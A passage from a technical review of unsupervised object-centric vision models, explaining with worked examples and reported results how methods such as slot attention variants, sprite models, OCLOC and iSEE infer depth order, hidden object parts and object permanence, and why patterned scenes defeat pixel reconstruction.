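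### Assumptions about the slots, and later work

In *Identifiable Object-Centric Representation Learning via Probabilistic Slot Attention*, Kori, Locatello and colleagues (2024) instead restrict the distribution of the slots. They assume that the slots from all images together follow a mixture of distributions, and prove that the slots are then identifiable up to a defined set of equivalent solutions. A mixture with several clusters has more structure than the single round bell curve in the example with $u$ and $w$, so fewer transformations leave it unchanged. This assumption allows a pixel to depend on two slots, but it cannot restore the brightness of a completely hidden bar.

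Some newer results weaken other assumptions. *Diverse Influence Component Analysis* (2025) notes that theorems for object-centric decoders imply derivatives with many zeros. Its own method only limits the overall size of the derivatives, but it aims to recover single variables, and its connection to object-centric learning is still open. *Diverse Dictionary Learning* (2026) favours models with as few dependencies as possible between latent variables and observations. Images complicate this because an object that can appear anywhere affects every pixel in at least one image. For this reason, Brady and colleagues had let the pattern of dependencies change from image to image. *LinSlot* (2026) takes the slots as given and proves a result about the attributes inside them, such as colour or size.

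*Identifiable Object Representations under Spatial Ambiguities*, by Kori, Toni and Glocker, handles occlusion by using several views of each scene. The method combines slots from these views, separates what stays the same from what depends on the viewpoint, and has its own identifiability guarantee. An extra view can supply the grey bar's missing brightness if the bar is visible from there.

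## Depth order and hidden parts from a single image

Most models get only one image of each scene, without a second view that could show what the first one hides. From that image they have to infer which of two overlapping objects is in front and how the other continues behind it. The identifiability theorems do not cover occlusion, so the evidence on both points comes from experiments.

### What a swap changes

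The depth order of two opaque objects affects only the pixels where their complete masks overlap. In the picture of the cube and the ball, moving the ball to the front would turn 40 red pixels blue and leave the other 984 unchanged. In a 96 × 96 image, an overlap of 30 pixels is 0.33% of the picture. If two objects don't overlap, both orders give the same image.

Even so few pixels can give a strong signal if the other errors are small. Anciukevičius and colleagues report a mean squared error of 0.0006, on a brightness scale of 0 to 1, for their trained model on CLEVR-3, their dataset of images with two or three large rendered objects. If a wrong depth order makes 30 of the image's 9,216 pixels wrong by 0.5, it adds 30/9,216 × 0.5² = 0.0008, which more than doubles the error. If the two objects differ in brightness by only 0.1, it adds just 0.00003. Early in training, when most objects are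 still blurred or in the wrong place, the other errors could easily be large enough to hide even the 0.0008 increase.

The model can also remove the error without correcting the order, by leaving the ball in front and cutting 40 pixels out of its mask so that the cube shows through. A whole ball behind the cube and a ball with a piece missing in front of the cube produce the same image, so the reconstruction term is the same for both. The model will learn the order only if something else makes it favour whole shapes. Huang and Murphy (2015) build on this idea in *Efficient inference in occlusion-aware generative models of images*. Their model learns what shapes objects usually have, and the correct order is the one that makes the shapes consistent.

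### Separate variables for position, depth and appearance

The model of Anciukevičius and colleagues has three latent variables for each object: a position in pixels, a depth, and a short appearance code. It draws an image in three steps:

1. A decoder turns each appearance code into a small picture and a complete mask, always in the middle of a canvas.
2. The compositor copies each canvas to its object's position in the full image.
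3. Starting from the background, it blends the objects over the image from the farthest to the nearest.

If $c_j$ and $\alpha_j$ are the colour and complete mask of the $j$-th object from the back, each blend is

$$x_j=(1-\alpha_j)\,x_{j-1}+\alpha_j\,c_j$$

where $x_0$ is the background. This gives every layer the same weight as stick-breaking, but works from the back instead of the front.

Gradients cannot pass through this version of the model because its masks are binary, its positions are whole pixels, and its depth order changes abruptly when two depths cross. For training, Anciukevičius and colleagues let mask values lie anywhere between 0 and 1, represent each position as a set of weights over many pixels, and soften the ordering with a heuristic from *Soft Rasterizer*, a 2019 method for rendering 3D meshes.

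A simplified soft ordering for two opaque objects shows why this helps. Let $\Delta$ be how much nearer the cube is than the ball, and let the cube's share of an overlapping pixel be $1/(1+e^{-\Delta/\gamma})$, where $\gamma$ sets the softness. Suppose the cube has brightness 0.9, the ball 0.2, and the pixel in the photograph 0.9:

| $\Delta$, with $\gamma$ = 0.1 | Cube's share | Brightness | Squared error | Squared error, strict order |
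|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.27 | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.49 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.12 | undefined |
| 0.1 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.01 | 0 |

With the soft ordering, the error falls steadily as the cube moves nearer, so training can adjust the depths gradually. But if $\Delta$ is −1, the cube's share is less than 0.0001 and hardly responds to small changes in $\Delta$, so a model that assigns near-certainty to the wrong order receives almost no gradient to correct it.

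### Why the model draws whole objects

Anciukevičius and colleagues report that the decoder draws complete objects, even though many training images contain occlusion and it could have learned to draw truncated objects that look right only next to whatever hides the rest. They attribute this to a low-dimensional appearance code combined with explicit placement. The low-dimensional code discourages complicated shapes such as arbitrarily truncated objects. Explicit placement makes such a small code sufficient, because the decoder draws each object only in the middle of its canvas and does not have to learn how the object looks at every position in the image.

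Suppose balls come in 8 colours and 2 sizes, and a cube can hide part of a ball from 8 directions and by 5 different amounts. The decoder needs 16 pictures to draw every whole ball. To draw every partly hidden ball as well, it needs 16 × 41 = 656, because each ball can appear whole or be partly hidden in 40 ways. The appearance code would need about 5.4 more bits to specify how the ball is hidden, whereas the order of two objects takes one bit. The decoder has to be able to draw whole balls in any case, because some training images show them unobstructed.

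This works only if objects can't also change position inside their canvases. Anciukevičius and colleagues therefore changed the position term of the loss. It now compares the distribution of positions over all objects and images with a uniform one, instead of comparing each object's estimated position with the prior. This encourages the model to move objects with the position variable.

The argument also requires that objects sometimes appear unobstructed in the training images, or at least with different parts hidden. If every ball stood behind a cube in the same way, the decoder would only have to draw the bitten ball, and training would not favour the whole one.

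Anciukevičius and colleagues generated single objects from a model trained on full scenes and compared them with real images of single objects. They used the Fréchet inception distance, which compares two sets of images using features from a trained network and is lower when the sets are more similar. The distance was 87.8 on CLEVR-3 and 38.1 on multi-dSprites. These figures are hard to interpret without the distance for deliberately truncated objects, so the example images are better evidence that the generated objects are whole.

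### Results by dataset

The next table gives the model's scores on held-out images. Anciukevičius and colleagues count a pixel as part of an object's complete mask if the object's mask value there exceeds 0.3. They count that part of the object as visible if no nearer object's mask value also exceeds 0.3 at that pixel.

| Dataset | Visible masks, IoU | Complete masks, IoU | Correct order |
|---|---|---|---|
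| CLEVR-3: 2–3 large objects | 0.84 | 0.85 | 92% |
| CLEVR-5: 3–5 smaller objects | 0.78 | 0.79 | 74% |
| CLEVR-5 with varying background brightness | 0.64 | 0.65 | 70% |
| Two overlapping polygons | 0.83 | 0.90 | 87% |

The predicted depth order is correct most often on CLEVR-3, where objects are large and overlap more. Objects in CLEVR-5 overlap less, so training provides less information about order. Accuracy there is 18 percentage points lower, even though the test still counts only pairs that overlap by at least 30 pixels. Varying the background lowers order accuracy by another 4 points, but lowers the score for complete masks by 14 points.

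The complete-mask scores on the CLEVR variants are weaker evidence of completion than they seem, because they average over every object, and many objects in these scenes have little or nothing hidden. A model that reused its visible masks as complete masks would probably score well too, but the comparison does not include such a model.

The polygons are a harder test of completion. Each image contains two flat shapes with three to six edges, in random colours and sizes, with their centres so close together that they overlap in nearly every image. The complete masks score 0.90, higher than the visible masks at 0.83. One likely reason is that a wrong depth order lowers the scores of only the visible masks. If a model outlines the whole cube and the whole ball perfectly but wrongly puts the ball in front, the IoU of the visible masks falls to 110/150 = 0.73 for the cube and 60/100 = 0.60 for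 the ball, while both complete masks still score 1.

### Order without overlap

On CLEVR-3, the accuracy of the depth order depends on how much overlap the test requires:

| Minimum overlap | Correct order |
|---|---|
| 90 pixels | 94.7% |
| 30 pixels | 92% |
| none | 83.3% |

Anciukevičius and colleagues attribute the lowest accuracy to the missing training signal. This explains why accuracy falls, but not why it remains 33 points above chance.

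Arithmetic probably explains part of the result. Without a minimum overlap, the test includes every pair of objects, many of which do overlap. If the model correctly ordered 92% of the pairs with at least 30 pixels of overlap and guessed on the rest, about 79% of all pairs would need that much overlap to produce an average of 83.3%. That seems high for images of up to three objects, though the paper does not give the share.

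The rest may come from perspective. The camera in CLEVR looks down at a floor, so nearer objects tend to appear larger and lower in the picture. The encoder estimates each object's depth from the image and the object's position. If it learns from overlapping pairs that the lower object is usually in front, it will apply the same rule to pairs that do not overlap. Anciukevičius and colleagues did not test this explanation, so it is an inference. A direct test would place flat shapes apart at random heights, where the rule should give no better than 50% accuracy.

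The same rule could also explain some of the 92% on overlapping pairs, because a model could order a cube and a ball by their heights in the picture without using the broken outline. The polygon images have no floor or perspective, and neither size nor position indicates which polygon is in front, so the 87% on polygons is the clearest evidence that the model infers order from occlusion itself.

### Explaining the front object first

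Another approach is to find the nearest object, remove it from the image, and continue with what remains. CST-VAE, the model of Huang and Murphy, did this in 2015. It describes each layer by a content code and six numbers for the pose. At each step the encoder first estimates the pose, then uses it to bring the object into a standard position, and only then estimates the content. The decoder draws the object, and the model subtracts this drawing from the image:

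$$r_{i+1}=\max(0,\ r_i-L_i)$$

Here $r_i$ is the part of the image still unexplained before step $i$, and $L_i$ is the layer drawn in that step. Subtracting the front digit leaves a black gap in the rear digit where their white strokes cross. The next step has to recognise the rear digit despite the gap, and its decoder fills the gap because it has learned to draw whole digits.

Huang and Murphy trained CST-VAE on 100,000 images, each with two handwritten digits on a black background of 50 × 50 pixels. They then trained a classifier on the codes and counted an image as correct only if the classifier identified both digits. Chance accuracy is 1.8%. The classifier was almost twice as accurate with CST-VAE's codes as with those of an ordinary variational autoencoder with about the same number of latent variables. The separated layers also often matched the original digits. These results show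 that the codes represent the digits separately, but they don't measure depth order. The images would be a poor test of order because the pixels where two white strokes cross are white whichever digit is on top.

*Towards causal generative scene models via competition of experts* (von Kügelgen, Ustyuzhaninov and colleagues, 2020) also decomposes scenes from front to back. Its model, ECON, has several separate networks called experts, ideally one for each kind of object and one for the background. At every step, each expert selects a region of the unexplained part of the image and reconstructs it. The winning expert is trained on its region, which is then removed from the unexplained part. Experts for foreground objects should win early because a whole shape is easier to reconstruct than a partly hidden one.

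ECON completes hidden parts through a small change to MONet's loss. MONet has to reproduce the mask of each visible region from that region's vector, so its loss penalizes drawing the hidden part of a ball. ECON compares the drawn mask with the selected region only at pixels that are not yet explained. Once an expert has explained the cube's 150 pixels, the ball's expert can draw anything there without penalty. Since it also has to draw balls that nothing covers, the easiest solution is to draw the whole ball every time.

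The results depended on how the winning expert was chosen. When von Kügelgen and colleagues scored experts partly on colour, and the objects had random colours, each expert specialised in one colour and kept winning objects of that colour. Scoring on shape alone encouraged experts to specialise in circles, squares or triangles, and picking winners with probability proportional to their scores helped prevent one expert from taking over early in training. A model trained on scenes with three objects could then divide scenes with four, including two of the same kind. The evidence is limited to example pictures of flat shapes, with no scores for depth order or complete masks. The number of experts must also roughly match the number of kinds of object, which requires some outside knowledge.

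### Predicting who covers whom

*Unsupervised Layered Image Decomposition into Object Prototypes* (Monnier, Vincent and colleagues, 2021) replaces the decoder with a small set of learned pictures, called sprites after Jojic and Frey's. Each sprite has colours and a transparency mask. For each layer, the model either selects a sprite and moves, scales and recolours it to match the image, or leaves the layer empty. With six sprites and six object layers, the model improves one layer at a time, which takes 126 reconstructions, instead of trying all 7⁶ = 117,649 possible selections.

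Monnier and colleagues first gave the layers a fixed order from back to front. This did not work well, because each layer came to specialise in a region of the image and the model could not reorder them. They describe this as a local minimum. For example, if the rear layer always draws objects on the left, but the left object in a scene is in front, the two layers must exchange sprites, positions and colours at once, because changing only one of these makes the image worse.

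They therefore let the layers keep their regions and predict for each pair which layer covers the other. Let $\delta_{jl}$ be 1 if layer $j$ covers layer $l$ and 0 if it does not. The weight of layer $l$ at a pixel is then

$$\pi_l=\alpha_l\prod_{j\neq l}(1-\delta_{jl}\,\alpha_j)$$

During training, a network predicts a value between 0 and 1 for each pair of objects, with $\delta_{lj}=1-\delta_{jl}$. Six objects need 15 such values, compared with 720 possible orders. If the cube and the ball are both opaque and the network gives 0.7 for the cube covering the ball, the cube's weight is 0.7 and the ball's is 0.3. These fractional weights let gradients adjust the order. After training, the model rounds each value to 0 or 1. The pairs don't have to form a single ranking, so the model could in principle represent three objects that each cover the next in a circle. Forcing the pairs to form a single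 ranking gave similar results.

On multi-dSprites, predicting the order raised the ARI over all pixels from 94.2 to 95.0, which Monnier and colleagues call a significant improvement. The gain is small in absolute terms because a wrong order changes only the pixels where objects overlap. For the same reason, a segmentation score is a poor measure of how often the order is right, and they do not report an ordering score. On object pixels alone, the ARI was 92.5 on multi-dSprites, excluding one failed run of five, and 97.2 on CLEVR6, both close to slot attention's scores.

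A sprite model draws every heart in every image as a copy of the same learned picture, or sprite, so it fills in the covered half of one heart using what it learned from hearts that were visible elsewhere. An error in the sprite therefore affects every copy. In a typical failure on multi-dSprites, the model learned a triangle instead of a heart, because a triangle fits a heart about equally well in three rotations. It then fills in the hidden part of every heart with the corner of a triangle. The method also needs a list of allowed transformations and about one sprite for each kind of object, so it suits hearts and squares better than objects whose shapes vary in many ways.

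### An ordering benchmark

*Generative Modeling of Infinite Occluded Objects for Compositional Scene Representation* (Yuan, Li and Xue, 2019) introduced GMIOO, which gives each object separate latent variables for location, size, shape and appearance. It also infers which objects are present where several overlap. Its masks follow the stick-breaking rule. Anciukevičius and colleagues note that the 2019 work handled only objects of a single colour on a known background, but Yuan and colleagues later ran GMIOO on all six datasets in their survey.

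The next table gives the survey's overlap-weighted ordering scores, averaged over the six datasets, and complete-mask scores for the three models that produce complete masks. GENESIS-V2, a successor to GENESIS, groups pixels by the similarity of their features.

| Model | Correct order | Correct order, more objects | Complete masks, IoU | Complete masks, more objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GMIOO | 84.6% | 82.3% | 0.708 | 0.647 |
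| AIR | 70.9% | 68.9% | – | – |
| SPACE | 66.6% | 65.0% | 0.630 | 0.543 |
| GENESIS | 60.3% | 58.4% | 0.105 | 0.076 |
| MONet | 58.3% | 61.9% | – | – |
| GENESIS-V2 | 57.4% | 61.7% | – | – |

GMIOO is clearly ahead, but 50% is too low a baseline for measuring its lead. The survey scores AIR and MONet because their layers come in a sequence. However, AIR adds its layers together, so their order has no effect on its images, and MONet's order is only the order in which it picks out regions. AIR still reaches 70.9%, so GMIOO's lead over a model with no occlusion is about 14 points, compared with about 35 over the 50% baseline. SPACE has a depth variable for every object but scores lower than AIR.

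Results on individual datasets suggest how models gain these points without modelling occlusion. On flat digits pasted at random places, MONet orders 48.1% of the weighted pairs correctly, which is about chance, and GMIOO orders 72.7%. On SHOP, a dataset of rendered household objects, MONet reaches 88.1% and GMIOO 94.0%. In a rendered scene, picking out large or prominent regions first apparently gives much of the correct order. This fits the suggestion that perspective helps on CLEVR-3. Perspective can't be the only cue, though, since AIR also reaches 72.6% on flat dSprites shapes, perhaps because it tends to find unobstructed shapes first.

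Yuan and colleagues suggest three reasons for GMIOO's good results on the flat datasets. It composes images much as the software that made them did, its priors encode typical positions and sizes, and it revises its estimates over several rounds, which helps with occlusion. On the most realistic dataset, which consists of scanned objects in front of real backgrounds, AIR has the best ordering score at 73.5%, followed by GENESIS at 63.9%, and GMIOO scores lower than both. Yuan and colleagues trained each model once per dataset, so small differences may be due to chance.

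GENESIS also uses stick-breaking, but its complete masks have an IoU of only 0.105. This low score partly reflects its poor segmentation in the survey. Von Kügelgen and colleagues also point out that the objects GENESIS generates have holes and missing parts, so they cannot be rearranged into new scenes.

### What the image determines

When two objects overlap, the image usually contains evidence of their order. Where they meet, the front object's outline continues and the other one's stops, so a model that has learned what whole shapes look like can recover the order from the image. The evidence is weak if the overlap is small or the colours are alike, and absent if the objects don't overlap.

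A hidden part leaves no such evidence. Suppose 90% of the discs in the training images are plain, 10% have a notch, and a cube covers the place where the notch would be. The best guess is a plain disc, which will be wrong 10% of the time. More training can make the 10% estimate more accurate, but a model still can't tell which kind of disc is behind this cube.

High scores for complete masks therefore depend on how predictable the objects are. CLEVR has three shapes in two sizes, so a visible edge of a sphere almost determines the rest. A random polygon is less predictable because two edges that disappear behind another shape might meet in a corner, or a further edge might cut that corner off. The 0.90 on polygons shows that the model's guesses are usually close in area, but the hidden corners may still be wrong.

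Older methods inferred hidden outlines from geometry alone. Nitzberg and Mumford's algorithm joins interrupted edges with a short, gently bent curve, so it would probably flatten the hidden lobe of a heart. A model that has learned the shape of hearts can draw the lobe, but it would also draw it if the hidden lobe had broken off.

A variational autoencoder could express this uncertainty, because its encoder outputs a distribution that can be sampled to produce several completions. Huang and Murphy mention this advantage but show only the average interpretation. The complete-mask scores in Anciukevičius and colleagues' paper and in the survey also compare one predicted mask with one true mask, so they do not test whether a model is less certain about hidden pixels than about visible ones.

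## What several viewpoints and video add about occlusion

When a cube hides part of a disc, a second picture taken from the other side can show whether the hidden part has a notch, and so can a later video frame in which the disc has rolled clear. These extra images remove some of the guessing about hidden parts, but only if the model can match each object across images.

### Several views without camera positions

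OCLOC, the model with separate shadow layers, learns from several unordered images of a static scene, without camera positions. Yuan and colleagues give each object one vector shared by all images of the scene, and give each image another vector for its viewpoint. To draw the ball in a given image, the decoder combines the ball's vector with the image's viewpoint vector and outputs the ball's colours, complete mask and depth score for that viewpoint. The depth score has to depend on the viewpoint because a ball that is behind the cube from one side is in front of it from the other.

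The encoder starts with random vectors for the objects and the viewpoints. In every image, the slots compete for features much as in slot attention. After each round, the encoder averages each object's vector over all the images and each viewpoint's vector over all the slots. If a slot represented the cube in one image and the ball in another, its average would be useless, so this step pushes each slot to represent the same object in every view. The viewpoint vectors don't correspond to any outside coordinate system, since turning the scene and all its cameras together by 90 degrees would leave every image unchanged.

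OCLOC's loss for one image still allows the ball to be drawn without the piece hidden behind the cube, but the same vector is also used to draw the ball in views where that piece is visible. Drawing a whole ball in every view is simpler than leaving the piece out of only one, which would require the ball's vector to encode where the cube stands.

Yuan and colleagues trained OCLOC on scenes with three to six objects and tested it with eight views per scene. They used four rendered datasets: CLEVR, SHOP (household objects), GSO (scanned household items) and ShapeNet (3D models). The GSO and ShapeNet scenes had realistic backgrounds.

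| Dataset | Complete masks, IoU | Correct order | Complete masks, 7–10 objects | Correct order, 7–10 objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR | 0.657 | 95.6% | 0.473 | 84.1% |
| SHOP | 0.554 | 82.5% | 0.424 | 74.8% |
| GSO | 0.746 | 98.5% | 0.600 | 94.6% |
| ShapeNet | 0.668 | 94.5% | 0.524 | 89.0% |

OCLOC's order scores are high. The best single-image model in the survey reached 73.5% on the same overlap-weighted measure, on scanned objects in front of real backgrounds. Some of the difference must come from the model and the images rather than the extra views, and Yuan and colleagues did not run OCLOC with one view to measure what the other seven add. The complete masks are less impressive, especially in crowded scenes.

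The comparisons with other methods measure only how well each method groups pixels. MulMON, which receives the true camera positions, has an ARI over object pixels of 0.907 on CLEVR and 0.212 on GSO, while OCLOC, which doesn't receive them, has 0.924 and 0.946. SAVi, a version of slot attention for video, averages 0.715 on CLEVR and SHOP when neighbouring views follow each other, but 0.046 when the views are shuffled, because it relies on each frame resembling the one before, as frames in ordinary video do.

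OCLOC was hard to train on several views from the start, so Yuan and colleagues used one view per scene for the first 100,000 steps, or 200,000 on the realistic datasets, to avoid poor solutions. The method assumes that objects stay still, so it can't use a view in which an object has moved.

### Depth from a moving camera

*Unsupervised object-centric video generation and decomposition in 3D* (Henderson and Lampert, 2020) models a video as the view from a camera moving through a three-dimensional scene. Its decoder gives every object a solid shape, a position and a direction of travel, and represents the background as a large shell around the camera, bent into the shape of walls, floors or streets. It then draws the objects over the background from the farthest to the nearest. The objects' positions determine their depth order, so depth order is no longer a separate variable.

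This setup can reveal the order of objects that never overlap, which a single image can do only through cues such as perspective. When a camera moves sideways, near things shift more in the picture than far ones. For a camera with a focal length of 100 pixels, the shift in pixels is

$$100\times\frac{\text{camera movement}}{\text{distance}}$$

If the camera moves 0.2 metres, a cube 2 metres away shifts by 10 pixels and a ball 4 metres away by 5. To infer depth from these shifts, the model needs the camera's motion, which Henderson and Lampert supply and consider reasonable to supply for uses such as robotics. Depth becomes somewhat ambiguous again when objects move. If the ball moves 0.2 metres in the opposite direction to the camera, it also shifts by 10 pixels. The loss penalises object speed, which should favour the explanation with a still object when both fit.

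Henderson and Lampert tested two sets of rendered videos, one of rooms with one to four still objects and one of traffic with one to three cars. With the better of two shape representations, a grid of small coloured cubes, the average depth error was 6% in the rooms and 20% in traffic. The predicted depth was within a factor of 1.25 of the truth for 95% of pixels in the rooms and 66% in traffic. These figures cover whole frames, in which walls, floors and streets fill much of the picture. Henderson and Lampert report no separate scores for the order of objects or for their hidden parts. Finding each object's 3D box was much harder, with an average precision of 0.33 in the rooms and 0.035 in traffic.

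Henderson and Lampert's model sometimes splits a car in two. They call this a mathematically correct solution, since two half-cars that move together produce the same video as one car. To keep the model from including strips of plain floor in objects, they penalise object outlines that cross areas where the image has no edges.

### Objects as things that move together

The parts of a car move together, and a method can use this directly as evidence against splitting the car into several objects. Gestalt psychologists used the term "common fate" for the tendency to see things that move together as one object. *Unsupervised Object Learning via Common Fate* (Tangemann, Schneider and colleagues, 2021) uses this principle to build a model of whole objects in three stages from rendered videos of an aquarium.

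The first stage tracks points through the video and groups those that move alike to produce rough masks of the visible parts of objects. In the second stage, a variational autoencoder learns to draw one fish at a time from crops of the video. Much as in ECON, the model made of competing experts, the loss ignores every pixel that the masks assign to another fish. Tangemann and colleagues also paste a randomly chosen fish over each crop and train the model to reproduce the fish underneath.

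The third stage composes new scenes with a "dead leaves" model, named after leaves falling on the ground. It places complete fish on a background one after another, and each covers whatever is already there. Occlusion comes from placement alone, and the model can generate scenes with more fish than any training video contains. This stage has no depth-order score because it does not infer the depth order of a given scene.

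The aquarium software exports the full outline of every fish, which allows a useful comparison. The first row below takes the true visible mask and uses it unchanged as the complete mask:

| Complete mask | IoU, all fish | IoU, fish at least half hidden |
|---|---|---|
| True visible mask, reused | 0.915 | 0.271 |
| Model trained on motion masks | 0.827 | 0.705 |
| Model trained on true visible masks | 0.883 | 0.782 |

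Averaged over all fish, the model scores lower than a method that doesn't complete hidden parts. It scores higher only when much of the fish is hidden. Averages over all objects, like the complete-mask scores on the CLEVR variants, can therefore conceal both success and failure at completion. The pasted fish help only a little. Without them, the model trained on motion masks still scores 0.669 on fish that are at least half hidden.

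Motion segmentation is the weaker stage. The best version found 67.4% of the fish and left the rest in the background, and many of its masks were imprecise. The object model tolerated these errors fairly well. SPACE did not find the fish when Tangemann and colleagues trained it on the same images in the usual way, but its object decoder learned the fish much better when trained with the motion masks, so the masks seem to provide information the decoder lacked. Motion segmentation also cannot produce a mask for a fish that never moves.

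### Why a slot loses a hidden object

These methods complete objects that are visible somewhere in the data. Tracking an object while it is out of sight is a different problem. Object permanence is psychologists' term for the understanding that a hidden object still exists, and the usual way of running slot attention on video hinders it.

In that method, the slots from one frame become the starting slots for the next. Each slot then takes a weighted mean of the new frame's features. Dividing by the slot's total share of the features keeps large slots from dominating, but it also gives a slot with almost no share a full-sized update.

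The earlier worked example with two cube patches and one ball patch shows the effect. After three rounds, slot A held the cube at (0.99, 0.01) and slot B held the ball at (0.05, 0.95). Now let the cube slide in front of the ball, so that all three patches are (1, 0). Slot B's share of each patch is only 0.9%. Its weighted mean is nevertheless

$$\frac{3\times0.009\times(1,0)}{3\times0.009}=(1,0)$$

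After a single round, both slots describe the cube and neither describes the ball. They are identical when the ball reappears and will stay that way. The learned gate in the full model can slow this down, but the update still contains only what is visible. *Dual-State Slot Attention* illustrates the same problem with a weak slot whose attention rises from 0.050 to 0.128 after the division, not far below the dominant slot's 0.194. To correct this, it multiplies the divided weights by the square root of the original shares. In the cube and ball example, this would shrink slot B's update to about a tenth of its size.

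*TSA* learns a number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 for every slot in every frame, and sets the slot to

$$\alpha\times\text{new value}+(1-\alpha)\times\text{old value}$$

When $\alpha$ is near 0, the slot keeps its representation of the hidden ball. $\alpha$ also scales the slot's weight in the decoder, because otherwise training would still adjust the hidden slot to help draw visible things. The model has no labels for when an object is visible, but a penalty on the average $\alpha$ encourages it to switch off slots that don't improve the reconstruction.

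The largest gain was on OVIS, a collection of real videos with heavy occlusion, where *TSA* raised HOTA from 8.1 for the best earlier method to 36.2. HOTA is a tracking score from 0 to 100 that combines finding objects with keeping their identities. For objects that never disappear, *TSA* scores 36.6 and the best earlier method 7.2, so much of the gain must come from segmenting and following visible objects better, not only from better memory. For objects that disappear for more than 20 frames, the scores are 23.7 and 3.7.

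### Holding appearance while position changes

Freezing a whole slot preserves what the ball looked like but also fixes its position, which is wrong if the ball keeps rolling behind the cube. *iSEE* (Paudel, Chhatkuli and colleagues, 2026) therefore divides each slot into 60 numbers for appearance and 4 for position. It builds on SlotContrast, from *Temporally Consistent Object-Centric Learning by Contrasting Slots* (2024). SlotContrast learns to reconstruct the features of DINOv2, a later version of DINO, and to make each slot similar to itself in the next frame and different from the other slots. iSEE adds three steps.

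**Detecting occlusion.** The model looks at a slot's shares of the patches before the division, when they still show how well the slot matches the frame. It compares the strongest shares with the highest value that the same slot reached earlier in the video:

$$\hat e_t=\frac{e_t}{\max_{t'<t}e_{t'}}$$

If the ball's slot once reached a share of 0.8 and now reaches 0.3 around the ball's last position, the ratio is 0.375. This is below the threshold of 0.5, so the model treats the ball as hidden. For the occlusion to end, the ratio must rise above 0.9, which here means a share above 0.72 anywhere in the frame. The model tests for hiding only around the last position because a slot can drift onto the cube and still have high shares there. This step has no learned parameters.

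While the ball is hidden, the 60 numbers that describe its appearance don't change. This requires features that don't encode position, so Paudel and colleagues use a version of DINOv2 without its position signal.

A small network called the walker tracks the ball's position while the ball is hidden. It starts at the patch where the ball was last clearly visible and, from frame to frame, spreads probability over nearby patches that look like a continuation of the same content. If a cone covers the ball and slides away with it, the walker can follow the cone. Its training target is the position where the ball's slot finds the ball again, so no one has to label the hidden path. Besides real reappearances, Paudel and colleagues use some stretches of video where the object is visible but treated as hidden. If the slot returns to a lookalike instead of the right object, the walker learns from the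 wrong position.

The main test uses LA-CATER, a set of rendered videos in which objects hide each other and cones cover a target and sometimes carry it off. Same-slot return is the percentage of occlusions after which the target is back in its original slot. The position score is the percentage of hidden frames in which the predicted box overlaps the true one, averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.1 to 0.3. Each row adds one change to the row above, with a static camera:

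| Model | Same-slot return | Position while hidden |
|---|---|---|
| SlotContrast | 32.2 | 6.6 |
| + detecting occlusion and holding the slot | 77.6 | 19.6 |
| + separate appearance and position | 71.0 | 6.9 |
| + features without position | 82.0 | 30.1 |
| + walker (complete iSEE) | 86.3 | 80.9 |

Most of the gain in the identity score comes from not updating a slot while its object is hidden, and most of the gain in the position score comes from the walker. Separating appearance from position worsens both scores unless position information is also removed from the features. RAM, a tracker trained with boxes, identities and visibility labels, scores 85.0 on position.

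The position test is lenient. A box of the right size can be off sideways by half its width and still pass every threshold. Paudel and colleagues chose low thresholds because their boxes come from a coarse grid of patches, and even in the last frame before an occlusion only 29.7% of the boxes overlap the true one by more than 0.5. However, their choice of occlusions makes the test harder. The target hardly moves in 550 of the 695 suitable occlusions, so they scored only 50 of those, plus all 145 in which it moves at least 10 pixels. The 86% is therefore not the rate for a typical occlusion in the dataset.

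Longer occlusions are harder, but iSEE still returns 77.5% of targets to their slots after those lasting more than about four seconds, compared with 23.9% for SlotContrast. With a moving camera, the figures are 64.2% and 13.7%. The moving camera lowers iSEE's position score more, from 78.7 to 46.3 for targets that a cone carries away, while RAM's score stays at 81. Paudel and colleagues attribute the drop to the encoder, which finds objects less reliably when the whole view moves.

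### Real driving video

In KITTI, which contains video from a car driving through real traffic, Paudel and colleagues found 39 occasions on which a car disappeared behind something and reappeared 0.1 to 2.2 seconds later. The car returned to its slot in 48.4% of cases with iSEE, 29.0% with SlotContrast and 87.1% with RAM. These percentages match 15, 9 and 27 cases out of 31, so apparently only 31 of the occlusions met the scoring conditions, and iSEE's lead over SlotContrast is six cases. There were too few real occlusions to train the walker, so it learned entirely from artificial ones, which they made by replacing the features of a visible car with features from elsewhere in the frame.

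On this evidence, object permanence without labels works well in rendered scenes with a still camera and much less reliably in driving video. Some of the failures come from the underlying slots. A slot can move to a similar-looking car during the occlusion, or the model can end the hold too early and attach the slot to another object. If the slot is on the wrong car when the right one disappears, the model can't correct the error later. The number of slots is also fixed for each dataset. iSEE keeps the appearance from before the occlusion and gives its predicted box the size of the last visible mask, so it can estimate where a hidden car is but not whether it has turned.

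## From rendered scenes to photographs

The tracker iSEE, which followed some hidden cars in real traffic, groups features from the pretrained network DINOv2 rather than reproducing the video's pixels. Most models that now work on photographs share this design. Older models, which reproduce pixels, separate the plain cubes and spheres of CLEVR almost perfectly but fail when objects and backgrounds have patterns.

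### Why patterns defeat pixel reconstruction

Suppose the cube in the example picture has black and white stripes, with 75 pixels of each. A slot that can draw only one colour does best with medium grey, which is off by 0.5 at every pixel, for a total squared error of 150 × 0.25 = 37.5. Two slots, one for the black stripes and one for the white, give no error. If the floor has black and white tiles, the same two slots can draw those too, so the loss favours grouping by colour over grouping by object. A decoder that can draw stripes removes this incentive, but Engelcke and colleagues found with GENESIS that a powerful decoder drew the whole image from one slot. *Semantic Slots for Video Object-Centric Learning* (2026) adds that pixel-based models often waste capacity on fine-grained noise.

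Karazija, Laina and Rupprecht (2021), in *ClevrTex*, built a dataset to test this weakness. They kept CLEVR's layout of 3 to 10 objects, but used three sizes instead of two and gave every object and background one of 60 materials, such as brickwork, forest floor or woven metal. The materials also change the shapes by adding relief or holes, and a monkey's head joins the usual cube, sphere and cylinder. The main set has 50,000 images. Five variants help to isolate the cause of a failure:

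- PlainBG: patterned objects on a plain background.
- VarBG: plain objects on patterned backgrounds.
- GrassBG: patterned objects on the same mossy grass every time, which a model could memorise.
- Camo: one material on all the objects and the background, so that only light, shadows and perspective reveal the objects.
- OOD: 25 new materials and four new shapes, for testing only.

Unsupervised scene decomposition models scored so well on existing benchmarks that it was hard to rank them by their scores. Karazija and colleagues tested ten of these models on ClevrTex, including MONet, IODINE, slot attention, SPACE and the sprite model of Monnier and colleagues, and found that none performed satisfactorily.

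Yang and Yang (2023), in *Benchmarking and Analysis of Unsupervised Object Segmentation from Real-world Single Images*, extended the question to photographs. They defined seven measures of how hard an image should be to segment:

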